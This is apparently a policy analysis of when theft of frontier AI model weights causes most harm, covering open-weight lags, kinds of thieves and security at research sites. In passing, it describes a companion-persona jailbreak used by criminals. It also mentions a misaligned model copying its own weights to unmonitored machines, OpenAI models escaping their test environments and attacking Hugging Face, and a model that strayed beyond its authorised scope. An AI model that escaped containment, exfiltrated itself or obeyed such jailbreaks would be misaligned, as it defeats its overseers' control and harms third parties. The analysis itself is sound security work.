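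This objection has some force, but people do use the newest open models for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, which is surely an exaggeration. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

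The size of the gap also depends on the index. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 to 337 on the index Raschka uses. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 to 47 for the same two models on a different index from the same company. The units of either index don't mean much by themselves, but someone who saw only the first pair of scores would probably think the models much closer than someone who saw only the second.

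Epoch adds that leading developers don't always release their best models, so open models are further behind the true frontier than behind the public one. Premise 3 concerns only released models, so this doesn't weaken it, but the four-month lag is a poor guide to what an unreleased model's weights are worth.

Even a correct figure in months is easy to underrate when models improve quickly. Suppose, in line with several recent estimates, that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every four months. Then

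closed model's task length ÷ open model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ 4), with the lag in months.

With a lag of four months, the closed model can handle jobs twice as long as the open model can, and with a lag of seven months, about 3.4 times as long. If the open model can handle jobs that take a person five hours, the closed one can handle jobs of 10 hours in the first case and about 17 in the second. Stealing the closed model adds nothing for a thief whose jobs take two hours, because the open model can already do them. It adds a great deal for a thief with 15-hour jobs if the lag is seven months.

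### When distillation and open weights fail together

Two of the argument's reasons why theft gains little, distillation and open-weight rivals, are not fully separate, because some open-weight developers may be keeping up partly by distilling closed models. The American agencies' advisory accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which make several of the strongest open-weight models, of such distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and GPT-5.5 had been on sale for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, so distilling GPT-5.5 could have affected only the later stages of training.

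The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. This is plausible, because the API's filters withhold most exploits from anyone distilling the model. The resulting open model would be further behind the frontier in the abilities a criminal would steal the weights to get than in those the developer already sells to everyone.

The dependence makes the argument weaker than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that each alternative has a 70 per cent chance of being good enough to make theft pointless. The chance that both fall short is 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) if they are independent, but 30 per cent if they always succeed or fail together. The real figure would be somewhere between the two, depending on how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation, which nobody outside the companies knows.

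Better defences against distillation could also make theft more attractive, because stopping rivals from copying a model's answers slows the open-weight models that make stolen weights less valuable. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese models, then three to six months behind, could fall about nine months behind because of these defences and tighter chip controls. Raschka's figure of 93 days for early December doesn't yet support that forecast, but the defences and chip controls are real policies expressly meant to widen the gap.

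### If companies stop publishing weights

Premise 3 also assumes that companies will keep giving away very expensive models. Some have become more reluctant. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only by API. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August while it finished safety work. Z.ai published them soon afterwards. Amazon, by contrast, has become more open. It published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Ergo is now the strongest American open-weight model by Raschka's measure, about six months behind the frontier.

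Governments could also restrict the publication of open weights, and open models that write working browser exploits give them a reason to consider it. Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, so a thief could still use the best existing open model, but that model would fall another month behind the frontier every month. A developer that had relaxed its protection of released models because open rivals were only four months behind would then need to tighten it again, which would not undo any thefts in the meantime.

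## Who could use stolen weights, and for how long?

The advantage of stealing a released model over using a free open-weight one varies a great deal with what the thief wants to do. The free model is a good substitute for writing fraudulent emails, but not for embarrassing a developer by publishing its best model. The advantage also shrinks over time, as other people get models just as good as the stolen one.

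### One server or thousands

Stolen weights are useful only to someone who can run them, and the first requirement is memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights at once. Developers don't disclose how large their closed models are, so Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, can stand in for them. It has 1.05 trillion weights. As there are eight bits in a byte,

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

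Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1.128 TB.

| Bits per weight | Memory the weights fill | Memory left on eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.10 TB | None (the weights don't fit) |
| 8 | 1.05 TB | 0.08 TB |
| 4 | 0.53 TB | 0.60 TB |

The remaining memory has to hold the intermediate results the model stores for each conversation in progress, which grow with the conversation's length. Suppose a long conversation takes 10 GB. The server could handle seven of these at once with 8-bit weights, and about 60 with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits usually reduces quality somewhat, but a thief may accept that.

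So one server can run a useful copy of a model this size, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour. Even a closed model five times as large would fit on three servers at 4 bits per weight.

By contrast, a public service handling a million simultaneous conversations would need nearly 17,000 servers, or about 133,000 chips, at 60 conversations per server. A real service would fit more onto each server, since most conversations are short, but it would still need a very large number of chips.

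Export controls and chip shortages therefore do little to stop espionage with a few copies. They are a real constraint on a thief who wants to serve a mass market, train the model much further, or run very many copies at once. On these assumptions, a state would need about 100 servers to run 6,000 copies of the model on separate hacking tasks, which is expensive but feasible. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that America should exploit its advantage in chips to the fullest and act more aggressively against smuggling. That would limit what China could do with a stolen model, but it could hardly stop China from getting eight chips.

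### An intelligence service

An intelligence service wants to use a frontier model without a foreign company reading its requests, which no API subscription allows. Running an open-weight model already gives it that privacy, so the only benefit of stealing a model is whatever the stolen model does better. The difference was large for breaking into computer networks in mid-2026, when the best American models could build exploits that open-weight models could not.

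Former officials think these services are interested. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, told the same hearing that anyone at China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat. Both were arguing for more effort against spies, and the article reports no theft of weights.

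Little besides the difficulty of the theft would deter such a service. Banerjee notes that a state's diplomatic relations would suffer if the world learned it had stolen an American frontier model. But he gives this as a reason for states not to publish a stolen model, and outsiders couldn't inspect a copy that the service ran on a closed network.

Attackers might worry more about being discovered during the break-in. Developers would tighten security in response, so Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only "one chance", although he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. A service that believed it had one chance might save it for something better than a model already on sale. But waiting is also risky, because the developer might fix the flaw the service planned to use.

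### A rival developer

A rival developer would want stolen weights as a starting point for its own models, or as a teacher whose reasoning and probabilities it can see in full. It can get part of this by distilling the model through the API, and if it loses access to one API, it can turn to another. The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, after Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) stresses that the report relies largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published technical evidence for it.

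Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If that is right, and every leading developer achieved the same, a rival would gain far more from stealing weights than it does now.

A company that sells its models around the world has more to lose from exposure than a spy agency does, and its products are easier to examine. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspicious model to see whether it is a stolen copy. A careful thief could avoid this by keeping the stolen model in-house and training a separate model on its answers. If outsiders noticed that the new model resembled Claude, they would probably suspect ordinary distillation, which is much less damaging to admit than theft.

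### A criminal group

Most criminals want money, and many have found it easier to steal access to a model than to steal the model. They break into a company's cloud account or find an exposed key, then run AI models at the company's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, dealt with several cases in 2026 and that some victims' bills reached $1 million. One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours.

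Symantec, a security company, caught another group with a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an AI agent that would run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, scanning for targets, stealing databases and installing software to mine cryptocurrency. Symantec says in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) that hijacking appeals to attackers because the victim pays for the computing while they stay anonymous and avoid account bans. Stolen weights would also let a group stay anonymous and avoid bans, but it would have to find its own chips.

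Hijacked access to a commercial model leaves the model's safeguards in place. The attackers Symantec described had to wrap their requests in a jailbreak that cast the model as a devoted companion and treated any refusal as betrayal. A group can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees also cite public reports that whoever breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

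Stolen frontier weights, then, add little to what a group can already get for ordinary crime. They would add more for a group that needed exploits that no open model could produce. A group might also demand a ransom for not publishing the weights. This would require no chips and could work just as well for a model already available by API. A criminal group's main obstacle is the break-in, because a company at SL3 should be able to stop most criminal syndicates.

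### A reseller

The market for hijacked access partly supports Banerjee's doubt that a thief could make money by serving a stolen model through a public API. A service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for what it claims are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's analysts believe it can make a profit only because it uses stolen API keys, so someone else pays for the computing.

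A reseller with stolen weights would have to pay for that computing. Suppose it rents eight H200s at $3 an hour each. There are about 730 hours in a month, so the server costs

8 × $3 × 730 = $17,520 a month,

and at Jet Night's price the reseller needs 292 subscribers to break even. With room for about 60 long conversations at once, one server might just serve that many people, provided that few of them set agents running all day.

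So a small underground service could perhaps cover its costs, especially if customers would pay extra for a frontier model without safeguards. It would also be more reliable than Jet Night, which has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. But the revenue from a few hundred subscribers at $60 a month would hardly justify breaking into a frontier developer. The business makes more sense for someone who gets the weights cheaply, for example from an earlier thief. A larger service would be easier to find, and the developer's investigators could subscribe and try the secret phrase.

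The reseller could sell copies instead. Banerjee thinks other states might pay $100 million or more, though he doubts the weights are worth that much. He assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would buy. Those countries tend to have capable developers of their own, so they have less need to buy a model. Each sale also makes the next one harder, because every buyer can pass the file on.

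### An activist

Someone who believes AI models should be free for everyone would steal weights to publish them. API access doesn't let them do that, so releasing a model by API doesn't remove the motive. The release may even strengthen it, since publishing a famous model makes a better political point than publishing one few people have heard of. The activist also needs no chips to run the model, only a place to host the file, because other people will run it.

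Banerjee thinks an activist is very unlikely to steal the weights unless AI makes attacking computer systems much easier than defending them, and he considers states more dangerous. He seems right about an activist's chance of success, but he understates the damage. An intelligence service has reason to keep its copy to itself, whereas an activist would give the weights to every criminal group and reseller that couldn't have stolen them.

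After a theft, the developer could do little to stop the weights from spreading. Futurism's *Rules For Thee* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and then sent a takedown request covering more than 8,000 copies. A weight file is much larger and harder to share, but people already download open-weight models with a trillion weights.

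Prosecution is the obvious deterrent, especially for an employee, whom the company can identify. Strong open-weight models may also weaken the motive to leak weights, because someone who wants the public to have a good free model can recommend Kimi or GLM instead.

Banerjee's list of thieves also includes a misaligned model that copies its own weights to computers its developer doesn't monitor. Escape would be no less useful to that model after its release by API.

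### Losing first place and losing usefulness

Newer models quickly overtake stolen ones. According to Epoch AI, the median stay at the top of its capabilities index was about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. A thief who wants to keep having the best model, perhaps to offer customers something unique, would often have to steal another within two months.

Most thieves don't need the best model in the world. They need one that is better than their alternatives, and for anyone who can use an open-weight model that advantage lasts until a free model catches up:

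months of advantage left = months an open model takes to catch up − months since release

If open models take six months to catch up with a frontier model, someone who steals its weights on the day of release has a six-month advantage, and someone who steals them four months later has a two-month advantage. This calculation supports relaxing protection as a model ages, but only for abilities that open models match on that schedule.

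Nevo argues that a model able to help with something terrible can still do so after a better model appears, and this is true of a stolen copy. But the theft adds less danger once anyone can download a model with the same ability, as happened when GLM-5.3 matched much of Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits.

A stolen model may become less useful for hacking even if it doesn't change, because defenders use newer models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit, as Mozilla did with 271 flaws in Firefox. Nothing comparable happens quickly in biology. If a stolen model could help someone make a pathogen, it would probably be about as dangerous two years later, unless vaccines or other defences had improved.

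A thief can also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. An intelligence service that had the best exploit-writing model for five months could use it to break into networks and stay hidden there after everyone else had an equally good model.

### The NovelAI leak

One small company lost a model that it was already selling. NovelAI, an American subscription service for writing stories with AI, launched an image generator specialising in anime-style pictures on 3 October 2022, Nieman Lab reported. Three days later, NovelAI announced on Twitter that someone had broken into its private code repository and leaked its source code.

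That announcement was about source code, but the company's later complaints indicate that the model leaked too. In a takedown notice that GitHub (2022) published in late November, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, said it had twice caught the same user "distributing our model and development code". The user's page linked to the leaked software and included a copy of the company's internal server code. Anlatan asked GitHub to remove the page and listed more than 20 copies that other users had made.

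The user had labelled the package "lowvram", meaning that it ran on graphics cards with little memory. People could therefore run at home a model that NovelAI was renting out by subscription. They could also train it further or merge it with other models by averaging the weights. Hobbyists commonly say that many later anime models descend from the leaked one, but the evidence for particular models is poor. For instance, in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Hugging Face discussion of a popular anime model, someone posted what looked like a complaint from Anlatan to Google about leaked weight files, and another participant dismissed the post as spam.

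The leak shows that some people want a model's weights even when they can buy access to the model. Within days of the launch, they wanted a free copy that they could alter.

The NovelAI leak is much weaker evidence about frontier models. NovelAI had built its generator on Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights had been public since August 2022, so hobbyists already had the software and experience to run it. The generator needed only a home graphics card, whereas a model like Mistral Large 4 needs a server. An anime generator also can't write browser exploits or help with biological weapons, and intelligence services had no need for one. The leak mostly threatened NovelAI's revenue, and the company evidently withstood that, since by the following March it was among the first customers for Nvidia's newest chips at the cloud provider CoreWeave.

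### What is known of frontier thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, so they presumably didn't count cases like NovelAI's. There seems to have been no public evidence since then that anyone has stolen a frontier model, although several incidents in 2026 sound like such thefts.

Some of the confusion is over words. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, uses "theft" for distillation. It also covers the Claude Code leak, in which a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of source code but, according to Anthropic, no weights. *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, citing Bloomberg, reports that an unnamed group gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, apparently through one of Anthropic's outside vendors.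 The group could send requests to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, but nothing suggests that it copied the weights.

In early October 2026, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, reported that hackers had used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. Its investigation found that in some cases they had reached datasets and partly built models. On 24 October, someone broke into a cloud provider that houses Fireworks' servers and accessed tens of thousands of files (UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) gives Bloomberg's account). Nobody has reported that either breach exposed a closed frontier model. But in the first breach, attackers reached unfinished models through a company that hosts them, without having to break into the developer.

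On 30 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about security threats, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, made a more specific request on 30 September. He wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and for details of their defences. He warned that theft by China could erase the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. None of the five immediately responded to Reuters, which broke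 the story (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*), and none appears to have published an answer since.

The companies' silence is hard to interpret. A company that had detected an attempted theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and investigators might also have asked it to. If an intelligence service had copied the weights unnoticed, the company would not know to report it.

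## What does theft before release add?

The earlier a thief takes a model, the longer the copy stays ahead of what the thief could get without stealing. Premise 4 is that an unreleased model offers abilities nobody can buy. A thief gets those abilities, may be able to use them to speed up its own AI research, and can attack while defenders are still preparing. The premise is sound for a thief who could otherwise have become an ordinary customer, but the release date matters little to one the developer turns away.

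### How long models stay unreleased

Developers use their models internally for months before selling them, and by the time a model is on sale, its developer is already using a newer one. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay on the security of internal models, therefore argues that a country already close behind the frontier could reach it only by taking internal models "hot off the GPU racks".

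Developers rarely announce when they finish training a model, but three cases from 2026 come with some dates.

| Model | First dated event | Limited release | General release | Time unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use from 24 February | Announced 7 April | Not planned | 42 days before the limited release, and no end date for general customers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI flagged it on 7 August | From 3 September | Promised for the following days | At least 27 days |
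| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, reported 28 September | None reported | Planned for October, then shelved | No end date |

Anthropic gives the February date in its system card for Mythos Preview. For Astra, the count starts from OpenAI's announcement in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability on its own scale. OpenAI was already testing the model by then, so 27 days is a minimum. OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations, while paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

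A model's dangerous abilities can delay its release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anyone who stole that model would get the same fault, which might make it a poor tool for careful espionage.

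A release can also be reversed. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and Dragos, kept their access, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. Anthropic had a successor to Fable 5 on general sale by September. During the suspension, customers could not buy Fable 5's abilities, but a stolen copy would have kept working.

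### What a thief would find

An unreleased model can be much more capable than the best one on sale. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four, while Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's next-best model, found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test what Mythos Preview found, even in a simplified version of the task.

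Astra made a bigger jump in hacking. OpenAI gave it 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit, and it also found and used two that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

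A thief could get most of this by stealing an unfinished model. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and Anthropic ran its longest biology tests of Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot. Based on automated tests, Anthropic believed the snapshot's risk-relevant abilities were comparable to the final version's.

The snapshot was also a "helpful-only" version, which developers never sell, so strictly speaking it will never be released. But once a model is on sale, stealing its helpful-only version mostly saves the thief the modest work of fine-tuning away the refusals.

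The thief also has to know which of a company's many internal models is worth taking. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic mistakenly exposed a draft blog post about Mythos through a misconfigured website before the official announcement. The draft would have helped a thief choose a target, since it described the model as a "step change" and warned that it foreshadowed models able to exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

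The weak point in premise 4 is that release doesn't make all these abilities available, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep the most advanced hacking abilities from general customers. Many dangerous abilities therefore still can't be bought after release, which makes the difference between before and after release less clear than the argument needs.

### The gain in months

A simple calculation separates the effect of release from the effect of age. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model.

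Let t be the number of months since a model's general release, so that t = −2 means two months before it. Assume that open-weight models catch up four months after release, which is Epoch AI's average under its looser test. A thief who could have bought API access gains

max(0, −t)

months of exclusive ability. A thief who is barred from the API, or who wants the uses that the filters block, has only open-weight models as an alternative, so the subtraction used earlier for a stolen model's remaining advantage gives

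4 − t

months, until the open models catch up and the gain is zero.

| Time of theft | Months gained by a thief who could buy access | Months gained by a thief who is barred or wants blocked uses |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release (t = −2) | 2 | 6 |
| On the day of release (t = 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Three months after release (t = 3) | 0 | 1 |

Release immediately ends the would-be customer's gain. It barely affects the barred thief, whose gain falls by one month every month, both before and after release. Stealing the model two months before release raises the barred thief's gain from four months to six. The extra two months are valuable, but two-thirds of the gain would remain on release day.

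Many real thieves fall between the two columns. A Chinese developer that reaches Claude through fraudulent accounts has access, but it has to keep replacing the accounts and can't use the model for anything it wants to hide from Anthropic.

The calculation counts months but not their value, and a month with an exploit-writing model is worth more to a spy agency than a month with a better essay writer. It also uses one average lag for every ability. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of up to seven months for hacking, which would raise the barred thief's gain on release day from four months to seven. The calculation assumes that the thief can use the model on the day of the theft and that the copy is as good as the version the developer eventually sells. It also leaves out any gains that last after the open models catch up, such as hidden access to a victim's network.

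OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can say how many months before release a theft of such a model would occur. The thief's exclusive access to that level of ability would last until the developer sold something as good or a rival matched it.

### The time defenders were meant to have

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general customers mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi writes that if anyone with a credit card had been able to use it, attackers would have had new exploits for essentially all the world's software. The previous August, the AI Frontiers essay had suggested that the months before release could serve as an "adaptation buffer" in which security firms used the new model to fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

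Anthropic put the idea into practice with Project Glasswing. On 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

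By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Maintainers had fixed these two. For many others, Anthropic withheld the details while it waited for fixes and published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known about the flaw.

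Eight weeks later, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It said the model found flaws so quickly that the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching them.

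Because of this bottleneck, an early theft would have been very harmful. A thief who copied the weights in March and used the model to search the same browsers and operating systems as the partners would probably have found many of the same flaws. A defender who finds a flaw has to confirm it, report it, wait for the maintainer to write a fix, and then wait for users to install it, while the thief needs only a working exploit. If the defender's steps take ten weeks and both sides find the flaw on the same day, the thief has up to ten weeks to use it. If an attacker instead waits five months for an open-weight model of similar skill, the flaw will already be fixed on every machine whose owner installs updates.

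Glasswing would still have had some value after the theft, because each fix works against a thief as well as against anyone else. One thief is also less dangerous than a general release without safeguards would have been. An intelligence service might use only a few exploits, to avoid drawing attention to the rest. But Anthropic had planned on a head start of some months. In June it said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If the theft had gone unnoticed, defenders would have kept working to that timetable while an attacker already had the model.

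The reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through an outside vendor happened during this head start. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* says Anthropic had found no sign that the problem extended to its own systems. Anthropic could cut off anyone who got in through the vendor, but not someone with a copy of the weights.

Defenders in Glasswing kept their head start after models of this class went on general sale, because Anthropic blocked Fable 5's advanced hacking abilities for ordinary customers. In October it opened those abilities to more security professionals through three tiers of vetted access. A thief who took Fable 5's weights in July would have had those abilities while partners were still fixing the flaws they had found. The head start shrinks mainly when attackers get an unrestricted model of similar ability, as began to happen when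 open-weight GLM-5.3 proved good at writing exploits.

### A faster research programme

A model that helps its developer build the next model could do the same for a thief. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI uses a GPT-8 internally to speed up its AI research and development fivefold. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research by as much, which would make it far easier to overtake the leader. In The Cipher Brief, Covino and Delaney worry that stolen internal models could give China long-term technological parity with the United States.

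How much this is worth depends almost entirely on the multiplier. As an illustration, take a thief who uses the model for six months:

extra progress = (multiplier − 1) × months of use

With Banerjee's fivefold multiplier, the thief makes 24 months of extra progress, enough to go from behind to the lead, but with a multiplier of 1.3 it makes less than two months.

The most useful public figures on real multipliers are for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's technical staff reported that, on average, the model made them about four times as productive on individual tasks as they would be with no AI. That looks close to Banerjee's figures, but overall progress speeds up less, because researchers who write code four times as fast still have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and some of the ideas fail. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that reaching twice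 would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

Those two statements imply a rough multiplier. If progress rises as a fixed power, a, of productivity, then a fortyfold gain in productivity doubles progress:

40^a = 2, so a ≈ 0.19 and 4^a ≈ 1.3.

So Mythos Preview would have made Anthropic's research about 30 per cent faster. The fixed power is a simplification, and it would surely fail for a model that could replace researchers, which may be what Banerjee has in mind. Mythos Preview was well short of that. In a survey of 18 Anthropic employees, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than first claimed.

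Anthropic's later index looks more dramatic. The company reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures a share of the work, which is different from the speed of the whole. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go

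1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because Claude's own work takes time and computing. Still, 26 per cent is a long way from evidence of a fivefold speed-up.

The speed-up would be much more valuable to a thief if it compounded, with better models speeding up research and faster research producing better models. New ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, so each better model has to help research by more than the difficulty grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Its rough estimate of the actual figure since the launch of coding agents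 is 9 per cent.

They add that the figure has been rising and that they can't rule out crossing the threshold soon. In a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose". The result is therefore weak evidence about next year, but it gives reason to doubt that a thief today would get a lead that widens by itself. Below the threshold, the boost from a stolen model fades unless its new owner also adds people and chips.

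The 9 per cent figure also helps with a comparison that matters more to the thief. Anthropic's fourfold gain is relative to using no AI, but any serious rival already has open-weight models or its own. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about 8 points behind the frontier on average, so switching from one of them to a stolen frontier model would multiply research productivity by about

1.09⁸ ≈ 2.

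An unreleased model would be further ahead and so give somewhat more. Overall progress would again rise by much less than productivity.

A thief also has to supply the chips for its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Running many copies of a stolen model as research assistants would take chips away from the thief's own experiments, which is a serious problem for a Chinese company that can't buy enough chips.

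At current multipliers, faster research is a modest extra reason to steal a model before release, and paying customers can get some of the benefit afterwards. That could change quickly if the multiplier came near Banerjee's figure. AI Frontiers' essay questions whether a company would sell a system that could speed up its competitors' research as much as its own. A developer with a true fivefold multiplier might well keep the model to itself, and the model would then stay unreleased for its whole useful life.

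## Can unreleased models be guarded more closely than released ones?

Premise 5 is that a developer can shift security effort from one model to another. This is true of some protections, since a developer can choose who may use a new model and which computers run it. But the same staff and login systems serve every model in the company, so protections that involve them can't be directed at just one. Release also limits the ways a developer can protect a model, because a model that answers the public has to run on machines connected to the internet.

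### Where the copies are

Before release, a model runs mainly on research clusters, groups of linked chips that the developer's staff use to train and test it. After release, it also runs on the servers that answer customers, which may be spread over several countries and cloud companies. By the earlier estimate, a service with a million simultaneous conversations would need nearly 17,000 servers, each with a complete copy of the weights.

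A thief needs only one copy, so more sites mean more chances. If n sites each have the same independent chance p of losing the weights in a year, then

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, the chance is about 3 per cent for three research sites and 26 per cent for 30 sites that serve customers. In the earlier illustration, a thief barred from the API gained six months by stealing a model two months before release and four months by stealing it on release day. Multiplying each gain by the matching chance gives

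before release: 0.03 × 6 ≈ 0.18 months

on release day: 0.26 × 4 ≈ 1.04 months

So release could make the expected loss nearly six times larger, even though a thief would gain less from each theft. That gain then falls each month, and on these numbers the released model has the higher expected loss until a little over three months after release.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on whether research sites are as secure as the ones that serve customers. If each research site had a 10 per cent chance of losing the weights, three of them would be about as risky as the 30 customer-facing sites. Real sites also share software and staff, so a single flaw could expose many at once.

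Research sites may well have had weaker security. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This was a failure of containment rather than a theft of weights, but poor control over what leaves a cluster would also help a thief.

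OpenAI has since rebuilt those environments. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post from OpenAI, says the company's approach is to train frontier models on clusters that it cuts off from the internet entirely. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get out, to test whether the barriers hold. A public API could not run under the same isolation, because its users need to reach it over the internet.

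Developers disclose much less about numbers. OpenAI's two August posts on the security of its Astra model don't give the number of copies, sites or employees with access to the weights, so outsiders can't put real values into the formula.

### What a developer can set for one model

OpenAI tightened security around one unreleased model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability, it announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption for weights. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place.

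Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that all work involving Astra or cyber models required its strictest safeguards. It monitored reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools for any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it monitored every use of Astra with tools. Many of these measures are meant to contain the model, though encryption and network isolation also make the weights harder to steal.

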